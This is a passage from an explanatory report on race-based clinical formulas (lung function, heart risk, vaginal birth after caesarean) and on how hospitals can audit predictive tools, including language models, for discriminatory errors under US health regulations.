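| Moderate to severe impairment rating at work | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments a year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

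Because of the same recalculation, a Black firefighter could lose his job and qualify for disability pay. The firefighting row overstates the practical effect, because it includes many people who would never apply. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also questioned the estimates and expected a smaller impact. But *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found a similar pattern in the clinical records of 8,431 patients. The share of Black patients whose results suggested that their lungs held too little air rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the share of white patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

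It is less clear whether the new results are more accurate. Sporn and colleagues cite studies in which race-neutral equations were better at predicting deaths and lung disease. Diao's team calculated how often each equation gave the worse score to the person who went on to die or fall ill, and found that the two equations differed by about one percentage point at most. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* likewise found no advantage for race-specific equations in explaining breathlessness or abnormalities on chest scans. At the usual cut-off for normal, switching to race-neutral equations identifies more Black patients who are ill but also flags more who are not. Equal accuracy favours dropping race, because a hospital should classify patients by race only if doing so has some benefit.

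Kidney researchers could check their equations against directly measured kidney function, but nobody can measure how well a patient's lungs would have worked without childhood pollution, poverty or a dusty job. If such exposures had already reduced the lung volumes of the Black people counted as healthy in the reference data, the old equations treated damage as normal. If those lower volumes are harmless, the new equation labels some healthy people as diseased. The first could be true of some patients and the second of others.

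The most worrying evidence concerns lung cancer. Before removing part of a lung, surgeons estimate how much breathing capacity the patient will have left. Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* describes a study of this decision in which 15 of the 16 hospitals adjusted for race. The researchers randomly assigned 225 surgeons to versions of one case that differed in the equation used. Among surgeons given the race-specific estimate for Black patients (49% of capacity remaining), 79.2% recommended removing a whole lobe of the lung, compared with 52.8% of those given the race-neutral estimate (42%).

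The surgeons were judging written cases and would order more tests for a real patient, but they still seem to have overreacted to the lower number. *Association of preoperative lung function with complications* (2024) found that the choice of equation made no meaningful difference to the link between lung function and lung complications after this operation. Because changing the equation doesn't change a patient's risk, a hospital that switches should review its surgical cut-offs at the same time, or it may deny Black patients an operation that could cure them.

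Race-neutral lung-function equations are already widely used in academic hospitals. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed lung specialists in early 2024. Of the 66 respondents, 54% said their laboratory already used a race-neutral equation, and only 9% wanted to keep using only race-specific equations. However, only about half could correctly say how both kinds of equation would affect the results of otherwise similar Black and white patients. The survey probably overstates national adoption, because its response rate was 29% and hardly any respondents came from community hospitals.

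The VA paused its switch after about 30% of its laboratories had changed. The national office wanted to collect data and consult veterans first. Sporn and colleagues, who work at the VA's Jesse Brown hospital in Chicago, saw no good reason to wait. Their hospital had switched in August 2022, before the ATS statement. The delay is more defensible than they suggest because the switch could reduce some veterans' income, but waiting also prolongs any underpayment of Black veterans.

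### Heart disease

The race adjustment for lungs and kidneys usually made Black patients look healthier, while the one in the heart equations usually made them look sicker and so helped them qualify for treatment.

From 2013, American doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A result of 7.5% or more generally supported prescribing a statin. The equations had separate versions for Black and white patients of each sex. For 55-year-old non-smokers without diabetes who had a systolic blood pressure of 120, total cholesterol of 213 and "good" cholesterol of 50, the estimated risk was 6.1% for Black men, 5.3% for white men, 3.0% for Black women and 2.1% for white women.

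Doctors used the white version for everyone else. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 42 responses to a federal request for information about race in clinical algorithms. One professional organisation pointed out that the risk is generally higher among South Asian and Native American people than among white people, and lower among East Asian and Latino people. So although the old equations divided patients by race, they had no suitable version for many of them.

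In November 2023 the American Heart Association released a replacement called PREVENT, which leaves out race. Its developers used data on more than six million adults and added kidney function to the inputs and heart failure to the outcomes. Doctors can also enter a deprivation index for the patient's neighbourhood, which may capture some of what race stood in for.

Timothy Anderson and colleagues estimated how PREVENT would change who qualifies for statins in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2024, using a national survey of 3,785 adults aged 40 to 75. The average estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke fell from 8.0% under the old equations to 4.3% under PREVENT. For Black adults, it fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. If the treatment threshold stayed the same, the number of adults who qualified for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would drop from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.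 About 4.1 million of those who would no longer qualify were already taking one.

Diao and other colleagues published a similar projection in JAMA that year. They estimated that 14.3 million fewer people would take a statin or be advised to take one, and that the change would affect a greater proportion of Black adults than white adults. The lost statin and blood pressure treatment could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

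The old equations relied on people recruited decades earlier and overestimated risk in modern patients, so most of the projected change should not be attributed to removing race. PREVENT lowered estimates for all groups, and the average fell by 53% for Black adults and 46% for adults overall. The difference between those figures reflects the newer data and new inputs as well as the missing race term, so neither projection isolates the effect of removing race.

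Losing a statin prescription is not always harmful. The projected heart attacks and strokes amount to fewer than one for every hundred people who would lose a statin, and those people would also avoid the cost and side effects of a daily pill. The result depends heavily on the treatment threshold, which experts had chosen for equations that gave higher risk estimates. The American guideline on high blood pressure adopted PREVENT in August 2025 for deciding when some patients should start drugs. A hospital that installs PREVENT should use the thresholds that current guidelines pair with it. If hospitals kept the old statin threshold out of habit, millions of people would lose treatment without anyone having decided that they should.

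### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or try to give birth vaginally. A successful vaginal birth usually means a faster recovery and fewer complications in later pregnancies. But an attempt that ends in an unplanned caesarean is riskier than a planned one. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a group of US research hospitals, produced a calculator to estimate the chance of success. It first computes a score:

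w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI − 0.671 [if Black] − 0.680 [if Hispanic]

Further terms cover previous vaginal births and the reason for the earlier caesarean. The chance of a successful vaginal birth is e^w ÷ (1 + e^w), where e is about 2.718. Suppose a 30-year-old woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 27, has never given birth vaginally, and had her caesarean for a reason that is unlikely to recur. The calculator gives her a 73% chance if she is white, 58% if she is Black and 57% if she is Hispanic. Some doctors discouraged women from attempting a vaginal birth when the chance was below about 60%, so the race term alone could change their advice.

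Darshali Vyas and colleagues criticised the calculator in 2019, pointing out that its developers had left out being married and having private insurance, although both were also associated with success in earlier data. The estimates could also be circular, because doctors decide when to give up on a labour and operate. If they expect Black women's labours to fail and operate sooner, their records will confirm the low estimate.

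In 2021 the same network replaced race and ethnicity in its calculator with chronic high blood pressure. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues write in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) that high blood pressure explained the difference between the groups and that the new calculator is more accurate. Both claims seem too strong. Chronic high blood pressure affects only a few in every hundred pregnant women, so it cannot explain an adjustment that halved the odds for every Black and Hispanic woman. The developers also reported that the new version ranks patients about as well as the old one. In both versions, a woman who succeeds has about a 75% chance of scoring higher than one who does not.

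A calculator can rank women well and still give the wrong percentages for some groups. The network fitted the new version to births from the same registry, covering 1999 to 2002. In those records, Black and Hispanic women succeeded less often than otherwise similar white women. A calculator that ignores this difference will tend to overestimate the chances of Black and Hispanic women and underestimate those of white women, at least for births like those. The higher estimates could help close the gap if doctors' expectations caused some of it. If something else caused it, more Black and Hispanic women will go through a labour that ends in surgery.

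There is little evidence on how practice has changed since 2021. The share of American women with a previous caesarean who give birth vaginally was already rising slowly, from about 12% in 2016 to about 14% in 2021, so later increases do not show that the new calculator worked. In December 2021 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that a low score should not prevent a woman from attempting a vaginal birth. That advice may have mattered more than the new formula, because it lets a woman weigh a 58% chance for herself. Two years after the revision, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues still thought clinicians and patients needed more education before the new version would be widely used.

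### Whether race can ever belong in a formula

Opponents of race adjustments argue that race is a social category with no consistent definition, and that people within a racial group differ more from one another than the groups do on average. Adjusting for race can also stop researchers from looking for the real cause of a difference, such as pollution or poor access to care. Few of these critics want medicine to ignore race. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues reject race as a stand-in for biology but would allow algorithms to use it to account for structural racism and reduce inequities.

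Their opponents answer that a variable can improve a prediction without being a cause. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish two uses of a prediction. When a hospital rations a scarce service, patients compete for a high score, and using race to rank them raises questions of fairness. When a doctor and a patient weigh the risks and benefits of a treatment, both want the most accurate estimate, so including race improves decisions for every group if it predicts something the other variables miss.

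A 2024 study of bowel cancer in about 78,000 adults, by Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson, found that a reported family history of the disease was less informative for Black participants than for white ones, possibly because their relatives had less access to diagnosis. A formula without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race corrected this and put more of them in the high-risk group, who might then get earlier screening.

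Some professional organisations made a similar point in the responses that Jain and colleagues collected. One feared that surgeons would avoid minority patients if risk models left out race, because the surgeons' results would then look worse than expected. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, whereas Zink's team measured an error.

The two camps could settle more of this dispute by looking at what each tool predicts. Bowel cancer and heart attacks happen regardless of what a formula predicts, so researchers can test whether including race improves the prediction. Whether a labour succeeds depends partly on doctors who have seen the prediction, so accuracy is a less reliable guide. Lung equations define what counts as normal, so if the reference group's lungs were already damaged, an equation can match that group perfectly and still mislead.

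The argument for keeping race is therefore strongest for a tool like the bowel cancer formula. Even then, anyone who wants to keep race should first look for a better variable, such as how much a patient knows about her relatives' health. A hospital would also have to defend the racial classification under Title VI, and proof of better predictions would help but might not be enough. For the three tools in this section, the professional bodies have already chosen versions without race, and nobody has shown that the old versions predict clearly better.

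### What a hospital owes while experts disagree

A hospital has to choose a lung equation because its spirometer must use one. For most hospitals, the reasonable choice is the version the relevant professional body recommends. A clinic with six doctors has no way to judge the lung literature for itself, and OCR expects covered entities to consult medical associations. Khazanchi and colleagues think a hospital still using race-based lung equations after May 2025 may be out of compliance with Section 1557. That goes a little too far for a hospital that had considered the change and was phasing it in carefully, but it is a fair warning to one that had never discussed it.

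Other federal regulations, on workplace safety and veterans' benefits, still required race-based lung equations in certain programmes in 2025, according to Khazanchi and colleagues. The AMA's editorial panel agreed in July 2024 to recommend race-neutral equations in its impairment guide, but many states require older editions. A hospital that tests workers under a programme requiring a race-based equation can report that result on the programme's form and use the race-neutral result for the patient's care.

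A hospital that departs from the professional default should write down its reasons at the time, since the respectable-minority rule protects only a considered choice. The record can be short, but it should name the equation, list the decisions that depend on it, cite the evidence and set a review date. The list of decisions matters most, because the same equation could be acceptable for one purpose and harmful for another. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*, Sanja Stanojevic, who co-chairs the group behind GLI Global, warns against changing the equation without also changing its "downstream effects".

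Hughes (2024), in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, suggested a compromise in which laboratories note a patient's ethnic origin on the report but don't adjust the result. This doesn't hide the uncertainty, but each doctor must decide how much to discount the result, so two doctors could treat the same patient differently. A hospital would do better to agree on one approach and train its staff.

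Patients should hear about the disagreement when it affects a choice they have to make. One researcher told the federal inquiry that most of the women she interviewed about a calculator learned only during the interview that it used race. A woman deciding how to give birth should know that her percentage is an uncertain average and that an older version of the calculator might have given her a different one. A patient having a routine lung test does not need the history of spirometry, but the hospital should tell him if the new equation moves him across the threshold for disability pay, because he may want to apply again. Khazanchi and colleagues propose inviting patients whom the old equations disadvantaged to seek new ratings, as was done in the kidney waiting-time corrections. They would also accept race-specific equations for a limited period, to avoid sudden disruption for people who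 stand to lose benefits.

A hospital can also measure the effect on its own patients. This is easy for lung tests because the laboratory already has the volumes, so a technician can run last year's tests through both equations and list everyone whose category changes. If the laboratory tested 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and the rates in the 8,431-patient study apply, the equation without race would classify about 107 more Black patients and 46 fewer white patients as having restricted lungs. Reviewing those 153 records for ten minutes each would take about 25 hours, and the reviewers could start with patients who were waiting for surgery. A hospital that operates on lung cancer should do this before it switches equations, or soon if it has already switched.

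The childbirth calculator is harder to check locally. Suppose 40 Black women attempt a vaginal birth at a hospital in a year. The calculator predicts that 28 will succeed, and 24 do. A shortfall of four could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would need several years of births, or records from other hospitals, to know whether the calculator overestimates success. In the meantime, the hospital can make sure no doctor uses the score to refuse a woman who wants to try.

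## What an audit can measure

Most commercial tools are harder to check than a lung equation, because the developer keeps the formula secret and there is no second version to compare it with. Hospitals have to compare the tool's output with what later happened to patients. An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. List the tools in use. For each one, record the decision it affects, the version, the threshold and the staff who act on it.
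2. Inspect the inputs, including what is missing from them.
3. Check that the outcome the tool predicts is the one that matters for the decision.
4. Compare the tool's errors in different groups of patients.
5. Find out what staff do with the output.
6. Repeat the audit at fixed intervals, and whenever the tool, the threshold or the mix of patients changes.

A hospital can begin auditing a tool before buying it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* guides the buyer through the published research on a product. Its developers tried it on models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and concluded that a checklist alone cannot measure the size of differences between groups.

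Inspecting the inputs includes checking for missing data as well as for a race field, because gaps can matter as much. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes asthma models whose error rate for the poorest quarter of children was 1.35 times the rate for better-off children. This was partly because 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the others. An input can also mean different things for different patients. A history without hospital admissions is evidence of good health in someone who lives near a hospital, but much weaker evidence in someone who could never get to one.

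### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

A mistake in the third step is easy to overlook, because a tool can predict the wrong outcome very accurately. The standard example is the real model behind the cost-predicting tool discussed earlier. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined that model. Health systems used the model to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

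The researchers had unusually good access. A large academic hospital gave them the model's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the percentage of automatically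 identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the model. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of their costs understated how ill they were. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases reduce the care that Black patients receive.

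To find out how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
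| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome the tool predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected, and those patients were sicker but had lower spending. The resulting 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a repair can achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used knowledge of how ill each patient turned out to be.

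Doctors made most of the final decisions, so the researchers also checked whether doctors corrected the model. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have produced 26.9%. The researchers credit doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but by the study's own test, the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a tool's mistakes can make the same comparison for the fifth step of its audit.

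The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then had the model predict a mixture of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The national replication largely addresses the caution in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre.

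### What a search for inputs misses

The cost model used age and sex as inputs, so paragraph (b) would require a hospital to inventory it, but for reasons unrelated to its defect. An auditor who chose comparisons based on those inputs would compare old patients with young ones and women with men, and might never compare Black patients with white ones.

In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola argue that this weakness is general, since many of the best-known biased tools use no protected characteristic. They cite chest X-ray models that performed worse for underserved patients. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes a study in which models could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, an ability their developers had neither intended nor expected. A list of inputs would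 not reveal this ability, because the only input is the image.

The trigger may also push hospitals towards worse tools, because they don't have to mitigate a product without protected inputs, even if it is less accurate. La Cava and colleagues would instead start with tools that affect outcomes in which groups already differ, such as prostate cancer or waiting times in emergency departments. This is a better guide to where errors will fall, but they concede that someone must first define a "known disparity". A hospital can use inputs to build the inventory that the law requires, and known disparities to decide what to audit first, including tools outside the inventory. Proxies for disability often still count as unlawful discrimination, although accidental racial proxies may no longer do so.

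Testing for a proxy is difficult because the auditor has to guess which variable is acting as one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit method on artificial patient records in which they had planted the causes of unequal errors. The method alters suspected proxies and measures how much the predictions change. It identified the cause in all 144 cases when the researchers specified the correct proxies. When they specified the wrong variables, it missed all 48 cases where the model relied on proxies, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. An auditor who tests only a patient's postcode could therefore clear a model that relies on insurance status.

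### Four measures of error

Suppose a tool flags patients who may have a disease, and doctors later establish who has it. An auditor can then calculate several measures for each group:

- The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the tool fails to flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of well patients whom it flags.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill.
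- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk will have the disease.

No useful tool can satisfy all of these tests of fairness when the disease is more common in one group, unless it makes no errors. Yet each test looks reasonable. Ill patients want the same chance of being noticed as ill patients in any other group, well patients want the same protection from needless treatment, and doctors want a flag to mean the same thing whoever the patient is.

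La Cava and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size, in which 20% and 50% of patients have the outcome. The table adapts their case to 1,000 patients in each group. At first, the tool catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of well ones in both groups. The last column shows what happens if the hospital raises the threshold for the lower-risk group until its PPV matches that of the other group. (The counts in that column assume that scores follow a bell curve among both ill and well patients.)

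| | Higher-risk group (50% ill) | Lower-risk group (20% ill) | Lower-risk group, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 | 76 |
| Ill but missed | 100 | 40 | 124 |
| Well but flagged | 100 | 160 | 19 |
| Well and not flagged | 400 | 640 | 781 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| PPV | 80% | 50% | 80% |

When error rates are equal across the two groups, 80% of flags are correct in the higher-risk group and 50% in the lower-risk group. The higher threshold removes that difference, but the tool then misses 62% of the ill patients in the lower-risk group.

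The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. If p is the share of a group that is ill, then

FPR = (1 − FNR) × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The term p/(1 − p) is 1 for the higher-risk group and 0.25 for the lower-risk group. If both groups have the same FNR and the same PPV, the FPR must therefore be four times as high in the higher-risk group. Calibration runs into the same problem. Paulus and Kent point out that at any single threshold, a well-calibrated model will have different error rates in groups with different amounts of disease. La Cava and colleagues add that neither more data nor a separate model for each group can remove the conflict.

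### Choosing a measure and giving reasons

A regulator cannot reasonably require a hospital to equalise every measure. La Cava and colleagues invoke the principle that "ought implies can", and worry that developers will fear breaking the law whatever they do. But the regulation requires only reasonable efforts, and a hospital can choose the measure that matters most for a given decision and explain its choice. It should do both before it sees the results. Otherwise it could calculate every measure and report whichever looked best.

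Roy and colleagues choose a measure based on who reads the score, what they do next, and how much harm each kind of error causes. For a model that decides which patients get extra support after leaving hospital, they would compare false negative rates, because a missed patient goes home without help while a false alarm mainly wastes a nurse's time. They choose the same measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but would hold the number of alarms fixed so that staff don't start ignoring them. A false alarm can be more harmful when a model predicts death in intensive care, because it may lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with the family of a patient who would have survived.

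By this reasoning, a hospital auditing its heart failure score should start with the false negative rate, because a patient the score misses may lose years of life, while an unnecessary referral uses up an appointment. The hospital should still report the other measures, since a very low threshold would miss hardly anyone but fill cardiology clinics with healthy people.

The false negative rate has a serious weakness, because a hospital can count only the missed patients whom someone later diagnoses. Suppose two groups each contain 500 ill patients, and the score misses 100 in each. Doctors later diagnose 80 of the missed patients in one group but only 40 in the other, whose members see doctors less often. The recorded false negative rates are then 17% and 9%, so the group with worse access to care appears to be better served. Paulus and Kent call this kind of problem label bias, and warn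 that auditors cannot detect it without knowing how the data were collected. Their examples are thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors diagnose more often in affluent areas partly because they look harder for them there. A hospital can reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of unflagged patients for a heart scan.

Even a reliable measurement of a gap does not show what caused it. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, compared errors across 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. They concluded that such measures are useful as a routine check but cannot identify the cause of a difference. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital and she does not, she may have recovered, or she may have been unable to get there. Someone has to investigate the cause before choosing a repair.

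### Groups too small to test

The regulations prohibit discrimination on any combination of the protected grounds. A tool that works for women overall and for Black patients overall might still fail Black women. Even with only two categories for each of the six characteristics, there are 64 combinations. Testing all of them at the usual 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average, even if the tool worked equally well for everyone.

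La Cava and colleagues tested whether the groups in a real dataset were large enough to audit. They grouped 198,823 emergency admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, from 2011 to 2019, by sex, race, age and preferred language. By their calculation, an auditor needs at least 175 patients in each group to detect a difference as large as 20% versus 50%. Every group defined by a single characteristic was large enough, but only about 65% of the groups defined by all four were. Only about 20% of the groups defined by all four were large enough to detect a difference of 40% versus 50%.

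Their standard is strict. A textbook comparison of two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, would need only about 40 patients in each group to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 50%. A stricter standard makes sense for someone making hundreds of comparisons, but a small hospital that plans only one or two can use a less strict one.

In other ways, the calculation understates how hard an audit is for small hospitals. To reach 175 admissions, a group has to make up only about one in 1,100 admissions at the Boston hospital, but one in 57 at a hospital with 10,000 admissions. The calculation also concerns how often an outcome occurs, whereas an audit compares error rates, and only ill patients count towards a false negative rate. To distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 30% by the textbook method, an auditor needs about 290 ill patients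 in each group. If one patient in ten has the disease, that requires about 2,900 patients in each group, so a clinic with 1,000 patients could not make the comparison for any group.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues that in a group of only a few people, even an extreme difference may prove nothing. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the gap is 10 percentage points, the measure counts 4 points when the margin of error is 6 and zero when it is 12. This stops developers from retraining a model to correct random noise, but a zero can mean either that the tool is fair or that the group is too small to tell.

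An auditor should therefore report small groups as unresolved instead of listing them with the groups that passed. Roy and colleagues make a similar complaint about audits in general. A clean result may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor tested the wrong variables, or that the group was too small, and the report looks the same in each case.

A small hospital can still compare groups by one characteristic at a time, pool several years of records, and test one or two combinations chosen in advance because earlier research gives reason to worry about them. For other combinations, its doctors can read the records of patients the tool missed. If five of eight missed patients used wheelchairs and had no recorded weight, the hospital has found something to fix, even if the pattern is not statistically significant.

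### Repeating the audit

A tool can become less fair even if nobody changes it, because patients and record-keeping change. Roy and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that adds up small changes in the gap between groups and sounds an alarm when the total passes a set level. In their artificial data, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the sample of patients than on the disease the model predicted. An alarm level that works at one hospital may fail at another, so a vendor's default setting needs local testing.

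Repeating the original comparison every year is cruder but easier to interpret. Some health systems already compare their own models across groups. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, by Gupta, Sasaki and Crase, describes such a comparison for a model that UC Davis Health uses to plan care. The model's accuracy varied among demographic groups. If a hospital keeps its code and definitions, repeating the comparison takes much less work.

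### Which repairs work

Research on repairs is encouraging but weak. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, 86% of which reported success. The studies had no common definition of success, and none had tested a repair in live patient care. The reviewers also suspect that researchers publish their failures less often. Their search ended in November 2022, so the review does not cover the language models that hospitals have adopted since. The count is also not fully reliable, because the review lists the study of the cost model as observing no effect, although that study reported an 84% reduction in bias.

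The evidence does not favour one method for every tool, and the choice depends partly on whether the hospital can retrain the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, recommends starting with reweighing if the hospital can retrain. Reweighing makes records from under-represented groups count for more during training and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a postpartum depression model in which reweighing reduced the bias between Black and white women more than deleting race did. This is consistent with the kidney equation, where deleting race alone left Black patients with the largest error.

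A hospital usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, so it can adjust only the output. In tests by Roy and colleagues, setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 trials. Recalibrating the predictions separately for each group made the predicted percentages more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 trials. Both methods have worked less well on real data. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a team that tried race-specific thresholds and then recalibration on a model for detecting opioid misuse, and only partly closed the gap in missed cases.

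Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most dependable way to adjust a fixed model, but the law probably forbids doing so by race. If a vendor's model has a racial gap, the hospital can instead lower the threshold for everyone, add a second test for patients near it, press the vendor to predict a more suitable outcome, or stop using the model. Reweighing the training data is easier to defend than separate thresholds because the finished model applies one formula to every patient, but reweighing still uses race during training, and courts have yet to rule on it.

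### Language models and free text

A language model reads whatever staff type or paste into it, so it has no fixed list of inputs to inspect. A doctor's note may state a patient's race ("58-year-old Black man") or reveal it through a name, a neighbourhood or a request for an interpreter. OCR has not explained whether such a model has an input that "measures" race under paragraph (b). A hospital whose notes routinely state race would be prudent to assume that it does. Deleting explicit mentions of race will not settle the matter, because the model may still pick up the other clues.

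Researchers have tested language models by changing a patient's description while keeping the medical facts the same. In a 2025 study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release from the researchers' hospital, Mount Sinai, describes hospital trials as a next step, so these results come from written cases only.

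The size of the effect varies widely with the task. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays, adding labels for race or sex to otherwise identical requests. All three models changed some of their 25,380 recommendations, but the average changes were tiny, at most 6% of the distance between adjacent answer categories. The pattern also differed by model. Claude, for example, gave Black patients a slightly worse outlook and Asian patients a slightly better one than white patients. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found much larger racial effects. All ten model set-ups it tested were less likely to diagnose anorexia in Black and Latino patients. A hospital therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from another specialty or another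 model.

A hospital can run a small version of this test on its own notes. It should run each version of a note through the model several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. If the recommendation changes in 8% of cases when the same note is rerun and in 9% when the recorded race is changed, the recorded race has made little difference. The hospital should also test the exact instructions its staff give the model, since *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that changing a model's instructions showed promise in reducing bias.

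This test measures only whether a label changes the answer. A model could ignore race and still miss more disease in one group, for instance because doctors write shorter notes about its members. To detect that, the hospital has to compare the model's recommendations with patients' outcomes. It also needs to know which model it tested. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, asked a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 times on one day in October 2025 to choose between two patients with equal need. They reached the model through a name ending in "latest", which the developer can redirect to a newer model at any time. A hospital should ask its vendor for a fixed version and run its test notes again before accepting an update.

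## Who can carry out the audit, and at what cost

Comparing a tool's errors with what later happened to patients requires a statistician's time and a vendor that answers questions. A university hospital may have both, while a clinic with six doctors usually has neither. How much a hospital or clinic can reasonably do therefore depends on what the work costs and how much of it others have already done.

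### One hour or ten months

When OCR estimated the cost of its regulation, it assumed that an organisation could review all its decision tools for discrimination in one hour, according to La Cava and colleagues. They note that experts spent ten months on the kidney equation, which they call a two-variable model, and conclude that OCR's figure is probably too low by orders of magnitude.

An hour is too short. A hospital that uses 40 tools would have 90 seconds for each, which is barely enough to find the list of inputs. But the task force's ten months are a poor comparison, because the old equation had only four inputs and the task force was choosing a replacement for every laboratory in the country. A hospital that followed the task force's advice mainly had to reprogram a computer.

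A more realistic estimate falls between the two figures. Suppose the hospital spends five minutes per tool listing inputs, an hour testing each of the ten tools that worry it most, and 200 hours comparing patients' outcomes for the heart failure score. The total is about 213 hours, nearly all of it spent on the heart failure score. Listing the inputs takes only about three hours, so a hospital of any size can complete the inventory that paragraph (b) requires.

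OCR's 60-minute estimate does not cap the duty, so a hospital that stopped looking after an hour could not cite it as a defense. A small clinic could still use the estimate to argue that OCR never expected every provider to carry out a full audit of outcomes.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from an annual American Hospital Association survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023 and published the results in Health Affairs in January 2025. They found that 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had used their own patients' data to test models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to test for bias, which is about 29% of all hospitals surveyed. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in a larger system were more likely to have tested.

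A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found that use had risen to 71%, and that about three-quarters of the hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating it for bias. A rise that steep in one year suggests both some real improvement and a difference in how the two analyses counted answers. A hospital can also truthfully report an evaluation that was very superficial. Both surveys predate May 2025, so neither can show whether the duty in 92.210 changed anything.

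In the 2024 survey, hospitals in multi-hospital systems were also much more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones (86% compared with 37%). Independent hospitals are therefore less exposed to faulty models, though they still use the older scores and flowcharts that the regulation covers.

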